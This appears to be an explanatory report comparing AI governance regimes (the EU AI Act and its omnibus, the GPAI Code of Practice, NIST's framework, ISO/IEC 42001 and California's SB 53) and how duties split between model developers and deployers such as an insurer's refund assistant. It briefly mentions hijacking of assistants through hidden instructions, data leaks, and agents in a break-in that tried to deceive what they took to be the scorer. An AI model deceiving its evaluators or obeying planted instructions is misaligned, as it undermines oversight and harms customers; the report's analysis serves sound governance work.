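The insurer still has some duties in December 2026. Because it built the assistant, it must make sure customers know they are dealing with AI. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations* describes this requirement. The insurer must also help its staff learn about AI, though the omnibus no longer requires it to guarantee any level of knowledge.

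The postponement could discourage companies from replacing their models. Most of the new rules will not apply to a high-risk application already in use on December 2, 2027 until its design changes significantly, unless a public authority is meant to use it. If the bank launches its tool in November 2027, it may hesitate to replace the model in 2028, even with one that is harder to hijack, because the new model might count as a significant design change.

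### What the code of practice asks of frontier developers

The Act leaves open how a developer should test for systemic risk or decide that a risk is acceptable. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, supplies much of the detail. Independent experts drafted it for the Commission. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

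The safety and security chapter concerns models with systemic risk. It names four risks that developers must always examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Before release, the developer estimates how likely and how severe each risk is, compares the result with limits it set in advance, and adds safeguards where necessary. It then sends the AI Office a report on the model that explains why the remaining risk is acceptable. If the remaining risk is not acceptable, the developer should not release the model.

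Much of this resembles the frontier safety frameworks that developers had already published. Under the code, developers also give their reasoning to a regulator. The code calls for outside evaluators to examine a model, unless the developer can show that the model is as safe as one already assessed or cannot find a qualified evaluator. Developers still choose their own limits, so two developers could reach different decisions about equally dangerous models.

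Under the code, developers must also report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten, and other serious harm within 15. They would probably not have to report a leak like EchoLeak unless it caused harm on that scale. The code requires developers to assign responsibility for each systemic risk to particular people, with enough staff and money to manage it.

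A developer that signs the code can use it to demonstrate compliance, but the omnibus notes that codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption that a company complies. A developer that hasn't signed must show the Commission in some other adequate way that it meets its duties.

### Voluntary standards and California's SB 53

An insurer can start managing its AI properly before 2027 by using the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in 2023. The framework divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. For the refund assistant, governing includes deciding who may switch it off, and mapping includes listing the data it reads and the people it could harm. The insurer measures the risk by running hijacking tests and manages it, for example, by lowering the refund limit.

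NIST wrote the framework before AI agents were common. In February 2026 its AI centre, CAISI, started an AI Agent Standards Initiative. In related work, NIST is examining how companies can give each agent its own identity and permissions, and trace its actions to the person who authorised them. This would apply to cases like PocketOS's stray token.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, describes a management system for AI, with written policies, risk assessments, internal audits and regular reviews by senior managers. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets it. The certificate covers how the organisation manages AI, so a certified insurer could still have an AI assistant that sends refunds to the wrong account.

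California's SB 53, in effect since January 1, 2026, concerns only frontier risk. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and places the heaviest duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also send the state's emergency office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models inside the company. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

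| | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 42001 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who uses it | Any organisation | Any organisation | Frontier developers |
| Harm considered | Anything from unfair decisions to security failures | Effects on the organisation, individuals and society | Catastrophic harm |
| Responsible people | Clear roles and lines of communication | Assigned roles, with duties for senior managers | A published account of internal governance |
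| Incidents | Plans for response, recovery and communication | Procedures for reporting concerns and correcting failures | Reports to the state within 15 days; to an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Outside check | None required | Optional certification | Developers describe their use of outside assessors; no compulsory audit |

Ordinary risk-management tools, such as the risk register, transfer best. A register lists each risk with the person responsible, the controls and the evidence that the controls work. The insurer might enter "refund to an unknown account", name the head of claims as owner, and record the refund limit and the date of the last test. A frontier developer can use the same columns for "help for a novice in making a known biological weapon". The insurer can also record how often the event happened last year and what it cost, whereas the developer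 has to rely on capability tests and argument.

The practice of naming owners transfers to deployers with little change. At OpenAI, early warnings did not reach the people who restarted the tests. An insurer can have the same problem if its IT department receives the alarms but only the head of claims may switch off the assistant. Incident forms can also share fields such as the time, the model version, the tools the model used and the first person to notice. Their reporting thresholds have to differ, because an authority that was notified of every wrong refund would soon stop reading the reports.

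Thresholds based on the computing power used to train a model do not help the insurer, nor do rules for protecting model weights it never holds. Likewise, assessing how a credit tool affects rejected applicants would add little to a developer's work on biological weapons risks.

It is unclear how far either law applies to the break-in at Hugging Face. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before they are placed on the market. The Act therefore probably doesn't cover the research model behind most of the agents, though it may cover the agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. SB 53 covers internal use, but three of its four kinds of reportable incident require injury, death or catastrophic harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer in a way that substantially raises catastrophic risk, except in a test designed to provoke such deception. Some agents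 tried to deceive what they thought was the scorer, but it is debatable whether that met this standard.

### Who should bear the duties

Only developers can change the model, which is the strongest reason to place duties on them. If a developer spends £2 million making its model harder to hijack and 10,000 companies use it, the cost is £200 per company, and careless customers benefit too. If each company instead had to build its own filter for £5,000, the total cost would be £50 million, and the filters would probably work less well. Developers can also compare accounts to detect misuse, and few deployers could run a serious test for biological misuse.

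Deployers, however, decide what a model can reach. The insurer's IT staff need only an afternoon to restrict refunds to accounts on file. The model's developer doesn't know that the refund tool exists, let alone which account numbers are correct. If the law made developers responsible for every use, they would have reason to forbid many uses or to add blunt filters, like those that blocked Hugging Face's investigators. They might also demand to see more of their customers' data.

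These arguments support giving each duty to whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, if that party has the necessary information. The World Internet Conference similarly says responsibility should depend on control, access to information and the ability to respond. The Act largely takes this approach, but it assumes that a provider can get what it needs from its suppliers. A small company that builds a hiring tool on a large developer's model has little power to negotiate, and if the developer's documentation is vague, the company's risk assessment will be vague too.

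Dividing duties can also lead each side to rely on the other. The developer may assume that customers will limit the model's permissions, while the customer may assume that a well-tested model needs no limits. A contract can reduce this risk by naming the party responsible for each control. For the bank's tool, it could require the developer to announce model changes two months ahead and the bank to test the tool against forged payslips and documents with hidden instructions.

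### Whether information passes between them

The omnibus strengthened the rules on passing information down the supply chain. When a company turns someone else's application into a high-risk one, the original provider must supply technical documentation, disclose known weaknesses and allow access for testing. The omnibus also made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. But the original provider is exempt if it has clearly stated that customers must not use its application for high-risk purposes, which gives vendors an incentive to include this statement in all their terms. A separate rule still requires the provider of a high-risk application and its model supplier to agree in writing on the information and access needed.

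Fine-tuning leaves another gap. According to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), neither the Act nor the Commission's guidelines settle who must keep a model compliant when a customer changes it too little to count as the developer of a new one. The developer's documents may then no longer match the model the customer uses. The bank would have to document its high-risk tool anyway, but it is unclear whether anyone would have to document the insurer's refund assistant.

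The Act does less to get information from applications back to the model's developer. Deployers must report serious incidents to the provider of the application, but the bank is its own provider. The incident rules do not require it to inform the company that trained the model, so a fault that appeared at five banks might look like five unrelated problems. The bank can report the fault to the developer voluntarily, or the contract can require it to.

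Nobody seems to have systematically measured how well information passes between developers and deployers, and the evidence from known incidents is mixed. OpenAI eventually published a detailed account of the attack on Hugging Face, but had taken a week after the break-in to recognise its own agents. Microsoft's customers learned of the ReLeak flaws only after they were fixed.

Governments have done little so far to fill these gaps. The World Internet Conference examined public information on 24 countries up to August 2026 and found that at most seven of them (fewer than 30%) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. This figure covers only government arrangements, so it doesn't show how often companies tell each other about near misses, such as forbidden payments that a refund limit blocked.
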